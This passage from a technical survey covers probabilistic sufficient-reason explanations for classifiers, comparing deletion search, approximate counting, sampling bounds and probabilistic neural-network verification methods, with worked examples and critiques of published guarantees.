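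A rough count can be enough when failures are rare. If ApproxMC7 with ε = 13 estimates a failure rate of one in a million, its guarantee bounds the true rate at 14 in a million, so the explanation easily meets a threshold of 0.9999. On one of the binarized-network formulas, ApproxMC7 finished in 54 seconds with three solver calls, while ApproxMC6 did not finish within the 100-second limit.

A known hardness result for approximate counting does not rule out sampling, because it covers only small errors. Chakraborty and colleagues report that counting solutions is still hard when the estimate may differ from the true count by a fixed amount, which is the kind of tolerance sampling provides. Their result covers only amounts up to 2^(*n*/2 − 2) for *n* variables. For 20 yes/no features, that is 256 completions, or a tolerance of 0.00024 on precision, whereas a tolerance of 0.05 allows an error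 of 52,428 completions.

Counting is also useful when rules restrict the set of inputs. If only one combination of feature values in a billion obeys the rules, drawing random combinations and discarding the invalid ones is impractical. A counter can include any rule that is expressible in logic, such as those that Yu and colleagues extracted from data. Drawing valid inputs directly is not much easier than counting, because for arbitrary rules, generating nearly uniform random solutions is about as hard as approximate counting.

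However, some restrictions are simple enough for sampling, including the one in the 2019 audit. A program can draw a random input that differs from the original in at most half of the free features by choosing how many features to change, with the right probabilities, then which ones, then their new values. Sampling also works with any distribution a program can draw from, such as a generative model of the data, while ApproxMC weights all solutions equally.

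## Searching for a small explanation

Sampling and counting estimate the precision of one feature set. Finding a small set also requires a way to choose which sets to test, because a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets. The usual method starts from a large set that certainly qualifies and tries to drop features one at a time.

### The deletion algorithm

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva use this procedure:

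1. Let *S* be the set of all features, or a strict sufficient reason.
2. Take the next feature in some order and estimate the precision of *S* without it.
3. If the estimate is at least τ, remove the feature from *S* for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Return *S* once every feature has had its turn.

Ignatiev and colleagues found strict explanations this way, using a solver's proof instead of the estimate. The strict version is still used for neural networks, for example in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026). In the strict case, one pass is enough to produce a subset-minimal explanation. Suppose the algorithm cannot drop feature 5 because some completion would change the decision. That completion is still allowed after the algorithm drops other features, so it still cannot drop feature 5. Every feature that remains after the pass is therefore necessary.

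Precision is not monotone, so a drop that fails early in the pass might succeed later.

The three-variable example, which is not from their paper, is small enough to work through by hand with exact precisions. The function is (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃, the input is (1,1,1) and τ is 0.7.

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | {1,2} has 1, drop 3 | {1} has 3/4, drop 2 | empty set has 5/8, keep 1 | {1} |
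| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3} has 1/2, keep 1 | {1,3} has 1/2, keep 2 | {1,2} has 1, drop 3 | {1,2} |

The second result is not even locally minimal, since {1} and {2} each have a precision of 3/4. The algorithm tested features 1 and 2 while *x*₃ was still fixed at 1, which lowers the precision. Once *x*₃ is free, either feature 1 or feature 2 could be removed, but the algorithm does not test them again. This happens in the two of the six possible orders that test feature 3 last.

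Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues had warned in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that standard algorithms may not return subset-minimal sets when precision is not monotone. The example shows that a single pass can also return a set that is not locally minimal, although Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva describe their output as locally minimal. This does not affect their guarantee on precision.

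### Repeating the pass

Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this. In the example, a second pass in the order 1, 2, 3 drops feature 1 and returns {2}. When a whole pass drops nothing, each attempt to remove one feature from the current set has failed, so the set is locally minimal by definition.

Every pass except the last drops at least one feature, so the worst case is *d* + (*d*−1) + … + 1 = *d*(*d*+1)/2 tests. For 784 pixels, that is 307,720 tests instead of 784. The total failure probability δ must cover all of them, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each test needs about 81,600 samples instead of 51,767. The worst case would take 25 billion network runs, or about a month at 10,000 runs per second.

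The search should usually take much less computation. If the first pass leaves 12 pixels, the second needs only 12 tests. To avoid reserving confidence for tests that never happen, a user can give the *n*th test a failure probability of 6δ/(π²*n*²), as Asiaee does for repeated checks. The user then doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance, and the 796th test needs about 88,000 samples.

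Starting from a strict explanation also requires fewer tests, at most 435 for a 29-pixel starting set. But the search can then find only subsets of that explanation, and Izza and colleagues note that some locally minimal sets are not part of any subset-minimal strict explanation. For the function *x*₁ OR (*x*₂ AND NOT *x*₃) at the input (1,1,1), the only subset-minimal strict explanation is {1}. The set {2} has a precision of 3/4, so it also qualifies at τ = 0.7, but a search that starts from {1} cannot find it.

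Repeated passes still don't guarantee subset-minimality. In the earlier example with two coloured features, they would stop at the pair (red, red), although the empty set qualifies. If the result is small, one can test all of its subsets. A set of ten features has 1,023 proper subsets, and testing them all with ε = 0.05 and a total δ of 0.05 takes 2.2 million network runs, or less than four minutes at the same speed. This becomes impractical for larger sets, since a set of 30 features has more than a billion subsets.

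### Choosing the order

The order affects the size of the result even when the result is locally minimal. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva give an example with a three-feature decision tree and τ = 0.7.

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | 0.75 |
| {1,3} | 0.80 |
| {2,3} | 0.75 |
| {1} | 0.60 |
| {2} | 0.56 |
| {3} | 0.70 |

Trying to remove the features in the order 3, 2, 1 returns {1,2}, which is locally minimal. The order 1, 2, 3 returns {3}, which is half the size.

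A common heuristic is to try dropping the least important features first. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues rank features by how much precision falls when each is dropped alone from the starting set. In this example, dropping feature 2 lowers precision the least, so the search tries it first and then reaches {3} regardless of which of the other two it tries next. In the three-variable example, dropping feature 3 doesn't lower precision at all, so the ranking avoids the bad orders there too.

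For networks and random forests, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate the ranking by sampling. A rough estimate is enough because a poor ranking can make the explanation larger but cannot invalidate its precision guarantee. The ranking therefore uses none of δ, as long as the later tests draw new completions.

A feature ranking computed once can become outdated as features are removed. If either of two features is enough to preserve the decision, dropping only one has no effect, so both rank as unimportant. But once one is gone, the other may be essential. An algorithm by Bassan and colleagues recomputes the ranking at every step. It tests removing each remaining feature, drops the one whose removal leaves the highest precision, and stops when any single removal would push precision below the required level. This ensures local minimality, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the result can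 still fail to be subset-minimal. Reducing 784 pixels to 12 also takes more than 307,000 tests.

The algorithm's loop condition is printed incorrectly. As printed, it stops the loop as soon as any one removal would fail, so the algorithm returns all three features in the three-variable example. The accompanying text describes the correct version.

An algorithm can also drop features in blocks. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva mention QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tests groups of features and splits any group it cannot decide on as a whole. This can save many tests. The precision guarantee still holds if the algorithm tests the set it finally returns, but QuickXplain's proof of minimality does not carry over, because it assumes monotonicity. For strict explanations, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on the network's output to discard features without needing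 to order them.

### Exact search on decision trees

For decision trees, a solver can find the smallest set exactly. Izza and colleagues give each feature a yes/no variable that states whether it is free. The number of completions that reach a leaf is then a product with one factor per feature:

- A free feature contributes the number of its values that are compatible with the leaf.
- A fixed feature contributes 1 if its value in the input is compatible with the leaf, and 0 otherwise.

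The solver frees as many features as possible while keeping

completions that reach leaves with the original decision ≥ τ × all completions.

In the small tree mentioned earlier, fixing only the third feature leaves 16 possible completions, and 3, 3, 9, 1 and 0 of them reach the five leaves. The first three leaves give the original decision, so 15 completions keep it. This is enough for τ = 0.93, since 15 ≥ 0.93 × 16 = 14.88. If the third feature is also free, only 21 of 32 completions keep the decision, which is too few, so {3} is the smallest explanation.

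A solver can use the same formula to check whether a given set is subset-minimal. It keeps the free features free, requires at least one fixed feature to become free, and looks for a solution. If there is none, no proper subset qualifies.

Izza and colleagues compared exact search with a single deletion pass, which also computed precision exactly. The table shows average results for τ = 0.9 on up to 500 inputs per dataset.

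| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Smallest set | Time for exact search | Set from deletion | Deletion results that are subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 1,241 | 5.6 | 4.64 s | 5.8 | 96.4% |
| dermatology | 71 | 4.0 | 0.35 s | 4.0 | 100% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 231 | 3.2 | 0.92 s | 3.3 | 99.0% |
| letter | 3,261 | 7.7 | 16.35 s | 7.8 | 100% |
| soybean | 219 | 6.1 | 0.94 s | 6.1 | 98.5% |
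| spambase | 141 | 2.4 | 2.15 s | 2.4 | 100% |
| texture | 257 | 5.4 | 2.20 s | 5.4 | 100% |

Deletion took at most 0.01 seconds on average, and its sets were at most 0.2 features larger than the smallest. Since subset-minimal sets are also locally minimal, the weakness of a single pass rarely mattered on these trees. On decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin, 94.6% to 100% of the results were subset-minimal, depending on the dataset and threshold.

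The same experiments also tested Anchors. On the spambase tree, with uniformly sampled data, its explanations had 28.0 features on average and a precision of 65.3%, and each took about 14 minutes to compute. Deletion with τ = 0.95 kept an average of 3.8 features with a precision of 96.5%. Deletion had an advantage in this comparison because it could calculate precision from the tree's structure, whereas Anchors had only the tree's outputs.

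Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva repeated the test, but estimated precision by sampling instead of computing it exactly. The average sizes were again within 0.2 features of the smallest on all eight datasets. They write that exact search is faster, but in their table sampling is faster on every dataset, taking 0.13 to 2.06 seconds compared with 0.35 to 16.35 for exact search. These times are not directly comparable. For the seven datasets in both papers, the exact-search figures are identical to the earlier ones, which came from a different computer and, for most datasets, fewer inputs. That may also explain why the sampled explanations for texture average 5.3 features, slightly below the supposed minimum of 5.4, or sampling may have accepted some sets with a true precision just under 0.9.

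Naive Bayes classifiers also allow exact tests. Such a classifier adds up one score per feature and compares the total with a cut-off. A program can therefore count completions by building a table of how many ways the first few features can reach each total. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with four features that take the values 1, 2 or 3 and a classifier that outputs yes if they sum to at least 8. The table shows that 50 of the 81 combinations produce a yes. Izza and colleagues run deletion with these counts on a classifier that predicts a listener's age group from five radio stations. With τ = 0.85, deletion reduces the strict explanation {1,2,5} to {1,5}, which has a precision of 7/8.

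### Why the tree results may not carry over

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva justify computing locally minimal sets for networks by citing an earlier finding that 99.8% of such sets for decision trees were subset-minimal. The seven trees above give a slightly lower average of 99.4% across τ = 0.95 and τ = 0.9. This average leaves out τ = 1 because the two kinds of minimality are the same there.

The search may not work as well on networks. On a tree, it starts from the features along the input's path, which numbered between 5 and 12 on average, so there are few subsets to miss. The precisions and the ranking that determines the order are also exact. A network can combine hundreds of pixels at once, so there may be more groups of features that can only be removed together.

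The tests on networks did not measure how often the results were subset-minimal. Checking a ten-pixel explanation would require up to 1,023 counts. Running all 1,023 would take more than three hours at about 12 seconds each, the average for the slowest of the digit networks described below.

### Random forests and digit networks

In the random-forest experiments by Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, probabilistic explanations were shorter than strict ones on all 17 datasets, with a median of 57% of the strict size. The largest reduction was on ionosphere, from 21.5 features to 2.9, and the smallest was on parity5+5, from 6.8 to 6.4. The labels in parity5+5 depend on whether the number of 1s among five features is odd or even, so a precise explanation needs all five.

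They also tried a larger starting set, containing every feature in at least one subset-minimal strict explanation. This changed the average final size by at most 0.3 features on 14 of the 17 datasets, but the average rose from 3.2 to 5.0 on adult and from 4.4 to 8.1 on twonorm. Since the threshold was the same, deletion must have left sets much larger than the smallest possible in many of these cases. The runs with larger starting sets also used a different feature order, so the results don't show which change caused the increases.

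The counting experiments at τ = 0.99 used binarized networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, with each pixel either black or white. The search started from a strict explanation. The table gives averages over 100 images per task.

| Digits | Strict explanation (pixels) | Probabilistic explanation (pixels) | Time for the probabilistic one | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s | 11 |
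| 1 or 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 s | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s | 0 |
| 1 or 8 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 150 s | 0 |
| 2 or 8 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 169 s | 0 |
| 3 or 8 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 118 s | 0 |
| 4 or 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 s | 0 |

Allowing 1% exceptions reduced the explanations to between 35% and 65% of the size of the strict ones. A strict explanation took only about half a second to find, but for the pair 0 and 8, the shorter one took almost 700 times as long, and 11 of the 100 runs hit the time limit.

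These networks seem unusually easy to explain. Their strict explanations have fewer than 30 pixels, compared with about 500 for the small digit networks of Ignatiev and colleagues. This is possibly because Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva took their encoding from a project that trains networks with many zero weights, and such networks may ignore most pixels. The results table lists precisions for the forests but not for the networks.

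Sampling would have been a realistic alternative even at this threshold. For 29 tests with ε = 0.005 and a total δ of 0.05, sampling would need 4.1 million network runs, or about seven minutes at 10,000 runs per second. The result would have a guaranteed precision of at least 0.985.

Nobody appears to have extended the counting-based search to larger networks since. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva left inputs with more than two values per feature to future work, because handling them would require combining approximate counters with solvers that handle arithmetic. Sampling has no such restriction, so it is the practical way to run the deletion algorithm on ordinary networks.

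### Sufficient but not minimal

One new test of the final set is enough to confirm its precision, even if earlier tests went wrong. Local minimality is harder to establish because it requires a separate estimate for every feature in the set, each showing that the precision is too low without that feature.

Even if all the estimates are within ε of the truth, repeated passes guarantee only that the final set *S* has a precision of at least τ−ε and that removing any one feature leaves a precision below τ+ε. *S* may therefore not be locally minimal at any threshold. For example, with τ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the algorithm could accept a set whose true precision is 0.935 and keep a feature whose removal would raise it to 0.965, so the smaller set would meet every threshold that *S* meets.

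A user can rule this out by comparing the estimates. If the estimate for *S* is more than 2ε above the estimate for every set with one feature removed, then *S* is locally minimal at some threshold in between. To establish this for τ itself, the user needs an estimate of at least τ+ε for *S* and estimates below τ−ε for the others. In the three-variable example, ε = 0.05 is small enough for the algorithm to make every decision correctly at τ = 0.7, because no set has a precision between 0.65 and 0.75.

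Images are much harder because each pixel matters so little. In the task with 0 and 8, the search dropped about 19 pixels while precision fell from 1 to roughly 0.99, an average loss of about 0.0005 per pixel. Resolving differences of that size takes a tolerance of about 0.00025, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires 56 million completions per test. Bounds that use the low variance near a precision of 1 would need fewer, but still millions. Bassan and colleagues say it is an open problem how to preserve minimality guarantees under approximation and how much error those guarantees can tolerate.

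### Fixing the size instead

In a search with a fixed threshold on the failure rate, a small estimation error can add many unnecessary features. One way to avoid this is to fix the number of features at *k* and look for the set with the lowest failure rate. If the estimated failure rates of all candidate sets are within ε of their true values, the true failure rate of the set with the lowest estimate is at most 2ε above that of the best set.

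Koriche and colleagues take this approach in their 2026 work on linear explanations, which assign weights to at most *k* features. They sample inputs near the original, record the network's outputs and look for the weights that best reproduce them while matching the output on the original input exactly. One method uses an integer-programming solver, which can prove that the weights it finds are optimal for the sample. The other, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, then sets all but *k* of them to zero and restores the exact match.

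The solver proved optimality within seconds on small and medium problems but not on the largest ones. Thresholding was much faster, and the failure rates of the two methods rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. A difference of that size is small for many uses but exceeds the entire 1% allowance in the digit experiments. In theory, the solver has the advantage when the sampled inputs are close to the original, because the number of samples thresholding needs grows exponentially as those inputs get closer to it.

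A linear explanation covers all inputs with the same weighted sum as the original, while a feature set covers inputs that agree with the original on every listed feature. For example, if two features have equal weights and the values +1 and −1, the linear explanation also covers inputs where these values are swapped.

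## Measuring failures in real-valued networks

Most neural networks take real numbers as inputs, such as an income or the brightness of a pixel, so a set of features has infinitely many completions and its precision can't be computed by counting them. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, fixing the features in *S* and letting the others vary gives a box with one dimension per free feature. If completions are uniformly distributed over this box, the precision of *S* is the share of the box's volume on which the network keeps its decision.

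Existing programs called verifiers either prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a region, such as a box, or find an input for which it fails. If the property is "the decision stays the same", a proof shows that *S* is a strict sufficient reason. A counterexample does not show what share of the box fails, which could be a millionth or half. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the task of measuring that share, which it calls the violation rate. Precision is 1 minus the violation rate.

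The methods below come from safety research, mainly on controllers for aircraft and robots. None of the five papers that present them computes an explanation, so using the methods for that purpose is only a possibility.

### Exact counting by splitting

The exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box contains any failing inputs and whether it contains any passing inputs. If it contains only one kind, the method stops dividing it. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. Adding up the volumes of the failing boxes gives the violation rate, with no chance of error.

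A sloping decision boundary never lines up with the edges of boxes, so the splitting could go on forever. Marzari and colleagues therefore round the inputs to a fixed number of decimals. In their two-input example, rounding to two decimals leaves 101² = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 fail.

The problem is #P-complete, as it is for networks with yes/no inputs. The proof translates a logical formula into a network so that each solution of the formula becomes exactly one failing input. In practice, the method took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and only two inputs. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

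### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, from the same paper, avoids most of the splitting by following one random path:

1. Sample failing inputs in the box and find their median along one dimension.
2. Cut the box at the median, keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
4. Scale the result up to the original box.

A failing input survives each cut with probability 1/2, however unevenly the cut divides the failures. Multiplying the number of failures that survive *s* cuts by 2ˢ therefore gives the right total on average. A single run can be far too high, so the algorithm also multiplies its result by 2^(−β). Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, so the scaled result overestimates the violation rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest result of *t* independent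 runs is too high only if every run is, which has probability at most 2^(−β*t*). This guarantee holds even when the cuts are uneven, although uneven cuts make the lower bound looser.

With β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, the lower bound holds with 99.2% confidence. Running the same procedure on the passing inputs gives an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues also claim 99.2% confidence for the interval between the two bounds, but either bound can fail, so the union bound guarantees only 98.4%.

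They tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. For one network, it took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. A later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), tested a million random inputs on the same network and property. This took half a second on a different computer, and 2.65% of the inputs failed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is between 2.49% and 2.81% with 99% confidence, a range almost nine times narrower than CountingProVe's. CountingProVe had already drawn enough inputs for such an estimate, since it used up to three million to find each median.

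It does no better when there are no failures. For another ACAS Xu network, it took 245 minutes to bound the violation rate between 0 and 2.54%. About 180 random inputs without a failure would give the same upper limit with 99% confidence, and an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that the network had no failures.

### Tolerance limits

The statistician Samuel Wilks published a result in 1942 that several of the newer methods rely on. Draw *n* random inputs from a box and record the network's lowest output. With confidence

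ψ = 1 − *R*ⁿ,

at least a fraction *R* of the box has outputs no lower than this. The recorded value is a **tolerance limit**. The result requires no knowledge of the network, and solving for the sample size gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln *R*.

For *R* = 0.99 and ψ = 0.95, the required number of samples is 299, as in the earlier zero-failure test. The two tests are equivalent if a positive output means that the decision stays the same, with *R* as the threshold τ and ψ as the confidence 1−δ. A tolerance limit does not restrict how low the output can fall on the remaining fraction 1−*R* of the box.

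The 2023 enumeration paper uses tolerance limits to map where a network is safe. Its algorithm, ε-ProVe, splits boxes as the exact method does, but replaces the verifier with *n* random inputs. It accepts a box if all of them are safe, marks it as unsafe if none is, and otherwise splits it, up to 18 times in succession. For the promise to hold for *m* boxes at once, each box needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/*m*)) / ln *R*

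samples. With *R* = 0.995, ψ = 0.999 and 10,000 boxes, this is 3,216, compared with 1,379 for a single box. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500. They take *m* to be the number of boxes in the result, but it should include every box tested, since each test is a chance to accept a bad box. Eighteen successive splits can produce up to 524,287 boxes, which would require 4,006 samples each.

In the experiments, the accepted boxes covered nearly all of the safe region. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, they made up 64.7% of the input region, compared with a safe share of 67.6% estimated by random sampling. An exact count on one two-input network found failures in 2 of 252 accepted boxes. In both, failures made up less than 0.05% of the box, while *R* = 0.995 allows 0.5%.

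Sampling measures the safe share faster than ε-ProVe, but it does not show where the failures are. A list of unsafe boxes could add the failures' locations to a probabilistic explanation. For example, it could show that the two listed features guarantee a loan except for applicants under 21 with no savings.

### Boxes from random forests

ε-ProVe can return thousands of boxes, and a list that long is not much use to a reader. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) present RF-ProVe, which looks for fewer, larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs as safe or unsafe and trains many shallow decision trees on different random selections of them. Each leaf that contains only safe inputs becomes a candidate box. The algorithm tests each candidate on new random inputs, discards it if any are unsafe, and stops adding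 trees when the boxes cover enough of the safe region.

On the hardest of four control tasks, 136 boxes covered 90% of the safe region after 66 seconds. ε-ProVe covered 85% with 4,929 boxes before running into memory problems. PREMAP, which guarantees that its boxes are safe, covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds.

The guarantee for RF-ProVe is weaker than stated, partly because the algorithm doesn't retest a leaf that already contains enough training inputs. The tree created that leaf because those inputs were all safe, so they are not an independent sample of the box. When Marzari and colleagues left out retesting altogether, up to 3.5% of the accepted volume was unsafe, compared with at most 0.3% for the full method.

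Second, the theorem limits failures to a share 1−*R* of the boxes' union, although the boxes can overlap. If two boxes each contain 0.5% failures and share nearly all of their safe volume but none of their failures, their union can contain almost 1% failures.

These boxes resemble explanations more closely than anything else in this line of work. The trees are at most five levels deep, so each box restricts at most five features. Each box is a short if-then rule with high precision, like an anchor whose conditions are ranges of feature values. To explain a particular decision, one could pick a box that contains the input and restricts as few features as possible.

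### Tolerance limits inside the network

So far, tolerance limits have applied only to a network's final output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) applies them to every neuron. Ordinary verifiers based on linear relaxation compute a range for each neuron's input and enclose its ReLU between two straight lines over that range. They must allow for the worst case in every layer, so the ranges tend to become looser with depth. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, instead takes each range from the lowest and highest values observed on random inputs. In a toy network whose true minimum output is −33, this raises the verifier's lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

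A range estimated from samples is usually a little too narrow, and the straight lines may fail to enclose the ReLU for values outside it. Each neuron's range still covers a fraction *R* of the inputs, but different ranges can miss different inputs, so the missed shares can add up. If 100 neurons each have a range that covers 99% of the inputs, there may be no input that all 100 ranges cover.

Depth alone does not weaken the guarantee further. Each sample runs through the real network, so a neuron's range in layer five does not depend on the sampled ranges in layer four. The final bound is valid for any input that lies within all the ranges. But the requirements on each range become stricter as the number of neurons *m* grows. For an overall coverage of *R* with confidence ψ, each range must cover 1 − (1−*R*)/*m* of the inputs with confidence ψ^(1/*m*).

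For *R* = ψ = 0.99, the paper's formula gives 459 samples for one neuron and about 2.5 million per neuron for a network of 2,048. These counts are too low because the formula covers only one end of each range. Covering both ends takes 662 samples for one neuron and about 3.1 million per neuron for 2,048. The main experiments used 350,000 samples, which guarantee about 91% coverage for 2,048 neurons and no coverage for one of the tested networks, which has 45,000 units.

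Checking precision requires none of this, because at the same settings, 459 completions without a failure are enough for a network of any size.

Linear bounds are more useful for claims about every input in the box. For such claims, Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by a margin that they estimate from the gaps between its most extreme values. They state that the final bound then holds everywhere with probability at least 1 − 2*mp*, where *m* is the number of neurons and *p* is the failure probability for one end of one range. But the margin relies on a large-sample approximation and an estimate of how quickly extreme values become rarer, and the stated probability does not account for errors in either. For 99% overall confidence with 2,048 neurons, *p* must be about 2.4 in a million, which is very demanding for an approximation. In the toy network, the widened range for the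 output ended at 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89, although the linear bound of 24.3 was still correct.

On two image benchmarks from a verification competition, PT-LiRPA settled all 96 cases in 14 minutes, while a leading verifier took 50 minutes and left eight undecided. PT-LiRPA's answers on those eight cases therefore can't be checked against a proof.

### Guaranteed ranges from probabilistic hulls

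Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples only to decide where to cut. Their algorithm keeps three lists of boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls: safe, unsafe and undecided. It repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Sample inputs in it, keeping mostly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
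3. Fit a regression tree to the samples and use its leaves as smaller boxes.
4. Run a verifier on each and add it to the appropriate list.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. An unrepresentative sample leads to poor cuts, which widen the range between the bounds, but the range is still certain to contain the true probability.

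Li and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. With uniform completions, it would be the box's volume. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, while basic splitting of the longest side did not finish within two hours. The widths varied more for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, from 8 to 65 percentage points. In that test, the algorithm did not split boxes with a probability below 0.001, to save time, and much of the total probability remained undecided.

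| Method | Bound | Networks tested | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | Certain | Two hidden layers of 32 units | 2 | 196–234 minutes |
| CountingProVe | Statistical | Small networks, ACAS Xu | 2–10 | 34–300 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | Statistical | Small networks, ACAS Xu, robot navigation | 2–22 | 0.3–76 seconds |
| PT-LiRPA | Statistical | Controllers and image classifiers | Up to 9,408 | About 7 minutes for each image benchmark |
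| RF-ProVe | Statistical | Control tasks, synthetic data | Up to 30 | 0.3–66 seconds on control tasks |
| Probabilistic hulls | Certain | ACAS Xu and versions with tanh units, rocket landing | 5 and 9 | 13 seconds to 22 minutes |

### A worked explanation

Bounds that hold with certainty could produce a probabilistic explanation with no ε or δ. The ReLU network for (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃ also accepts real inputs between 0 and 1. In this example, its decision is yes when the output is at least 1/2, the input is (1,1,1), where the output is 1, and the threshold is τ = 0.8.

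If *x*₁ stays at 1, the output is the smaller of 1 and *x*₂ + 1 − *x*₃. The decision changes when *x*₃ exceeds *x*₂ by more than 1/2. These completions form a triangle of area 1/8, so the precision of {1} is 7/8. The precision with yes/no inputs was 3/4, which would be too low for real-valued inputs.

A splitting method can reach a conclusion without knowing the shape of the failing region. Suppose it cuts every undecided square into four each round, and a verifier checks the parts. The results below exclude edges, which have no area.

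| Round | Area proved to keep the decision | Area proved to change it | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 2 | 13/16 | 1/16 | 0.8125 to 0.9375 |
| 3 | 27/32 | 3/32 | 0.84375 to 0.90625 |

After the second round, the lower bound is above 0.8, so {1} qualifies. The only smaller set is the empty one, which leaves all three features free. Two rounds of halving every side divide the cube into 64 smaller cubes. The decision changes throughout 16 of them, so the precision of the empty set is at most 0.75. This proves that {1} is a smallest explanation at this threshold.

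The same procedure quickly becomes impractical with more free features. Halving every side once produces 8 boxes for three free features, about a million for 20 and about 10²²⁴ for an image with 744 free pixels. Cutting near the decision boundary avoids many of these boxes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is still exponential. A search that drops features one at a time starts with few free features, so its first tests take little computation, but each dropped feature adds a dimension to the box.

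## Explanations that hold for every input near the original

Instead of allowing exceptions, one can keep certainty and shrink the region it covers. Each free feature may then move only a short distance from its original value. A set *S* is sufficient within radius *r* if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every completion *y* of *S* with |*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *r* for every feature *i*.

Papers call such a set a "distance-restricted" or "robust" explanation, and most write ε for the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each free pixel can become slightly lighter or darker when *r* = 0.05. An adversarial example is an input within the radius that gets a different decision, so it must change at least one pixel in the explanation.

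The ReLU network for (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃ shows how much an explanation depends on the radius. As before, the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, the decision is yes when the output is at least 1/2, and the input to explain is (1,1,1). Lowering *x*₃ can only raise the output, so feature 3 can always be free.

| Radius | Lowest output if only one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is free | Lowest output if both are free | Smallest explanation |
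|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | the empty set |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | {1} or {2} |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | {1,2} |

A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller one, so the smallest explanation never shrinks as *r* increases. The size of an explanation therefore means little without its radius. If no adversarial example exists within the radius, the smallest explanation is empty. For yes/no features, any radius below 1 allows no change, so this approach suits pixels and measurements better than categories.

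### Testing one feature at a time

A verifier can test a candidate set *S* in a single call by looking for an input that agrees with *x* on *S*, stays within *r* of *x* elsewhere, and gets a different decision. If the verifier runs out of time before it finds such an input or proves that none exists, the test is inconclusive.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds explanations from such calls by trying to free one feature at a time, as in the deletion search described earlier. In its example with nine features, the first three calls succeed, so features 1, 2 and 3 become free. Freeing feature 4 as well produces a counterexample, so it stays fixed, and the same happens with feature 5. Features 6, 7 and 9 can be freed, but feature 8 cannot. After nine calls, the explanation is {4,5,8}.

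As in any strict deletion search, a feature that fails its test must stay in the final set, because its counterexample remains possible as more features become free. The search therefore ends with a counterexample for every listed feature, so the set is subset-minimal: no feature can be removed from it, though a different set may have fewer features.

Testing all the features separately and freeing every one that passes can give a wrong explanation, although it would be faster. In the three-variable network with *r* = 0.4, freeing either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone keeps the output at 0.6 or more. But freeing both allows the input (0.6, 0.6, 1), where the output is 0.2 and the decision changes.

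Counterexamples found separately can be combined. If freeing feature 8 along with the features already free can change the decision, and freeing feature 9 instead can also change it, both must stay fixed for the rest of the search. A program can therefore search for many counterexamples in parallel, but to free a group of features, it must prove that the decision holds with all of them free at once.

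### The first verifier-based explainers

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues produced explanations that let the free pixels take any value. La Malfa and colleagues limited how far inputs could be from the original for text classifiers in 2021, and Wu and colleagues did the same for images with their program VeriX. VeriX's explanation for a handwritten 2 includes background pixels as well as parts of the stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the background pixels matter because ink there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

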